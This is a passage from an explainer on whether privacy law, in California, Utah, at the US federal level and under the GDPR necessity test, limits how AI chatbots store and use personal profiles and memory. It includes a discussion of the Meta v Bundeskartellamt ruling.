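California's protection for inferences has gaps. The right to delete covers information that a business collected "from the consumer", which may not include its own guesses about her. The right to limit the use of sensitive data doesn't apply if the business processes the data without "the purpose of inferring characteristics" about someone. OpenAI's US privacy policy uses almost the same words, so this right may not cover the user in the earlier example who stated her diabetes.

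Utah's law is the clearest example of a chatbot law that restricts advertising, but it probably doesn't cover a general assistant like ChatGPT unless people would reasonably believe that the assistant offers therapy. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It deals mainly with telling people that they are talking to a machine and with preventing self-harm, and doesn't restrict profiling or ads. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors and age checks that would require companies to collect more personal data from everyone else.

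The difference between the two systems affects what companies offer. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads and other content, but left out the EU and the UK at launch.

### Is a broad profile "necessary for personalisation"?

Providers can argue that people choose a chatbot with memory because they want it to remember what they tell it. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that providers are adding personalisation mainly in response to user demand, because assistants are often more useful when people can build on earlier conversations. An AI tutor, for example, can keep track of what a student has already learned. On this view, memory is part of the service, and narrowing it would make the product worse. Providers can also argue that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, as with the stomach ulcer and the fasting plan.

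Critics object that the necessity test becomes circular if the purpose is simply "personalisation", because any fact about a person is then relevant and "necessary" excludes nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that providers know personalisation can lengthen sessions and increase sales, which benefits the company but does not explain why the user needs a profile.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, Meta made a similar argument to the Court of Justice, claiming that personalised content was part of its contract with Facebook users. The Court held that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract. Personalised content did not appear to meet this test, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it, but the Court left the final check to the German court. Chatbot providers already offer temporary chats that work without memory,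 so it is difficult to argue that a profile is indispensable to the chatbot as a whole. They have a better argument if memory is an optional feature that the user has deliberately switched on, since she has then asked the chatbot to remember, though this doesn't show that the feature needs to remember everything.

The critics' argument is stronger when a company relies on a purpose as broad as "improving your experience". A provider may have a good case for storing data that it needs for a specific task. Planning a user's meals can justify storing her peanut allergy, for example, but not her messages about her divorce.

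Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the burden of proof is on the provider. General claims that users like personalisation would be weak evidence, given how little individual tuning added in PRISM-X. A provider could instead test each kind of data separately, for example by comparing answers with and without health memories, or answers based on the past three months of records with answers based on the past three years. If the older records made no difference, the provider would have little basis for calling them necessary.
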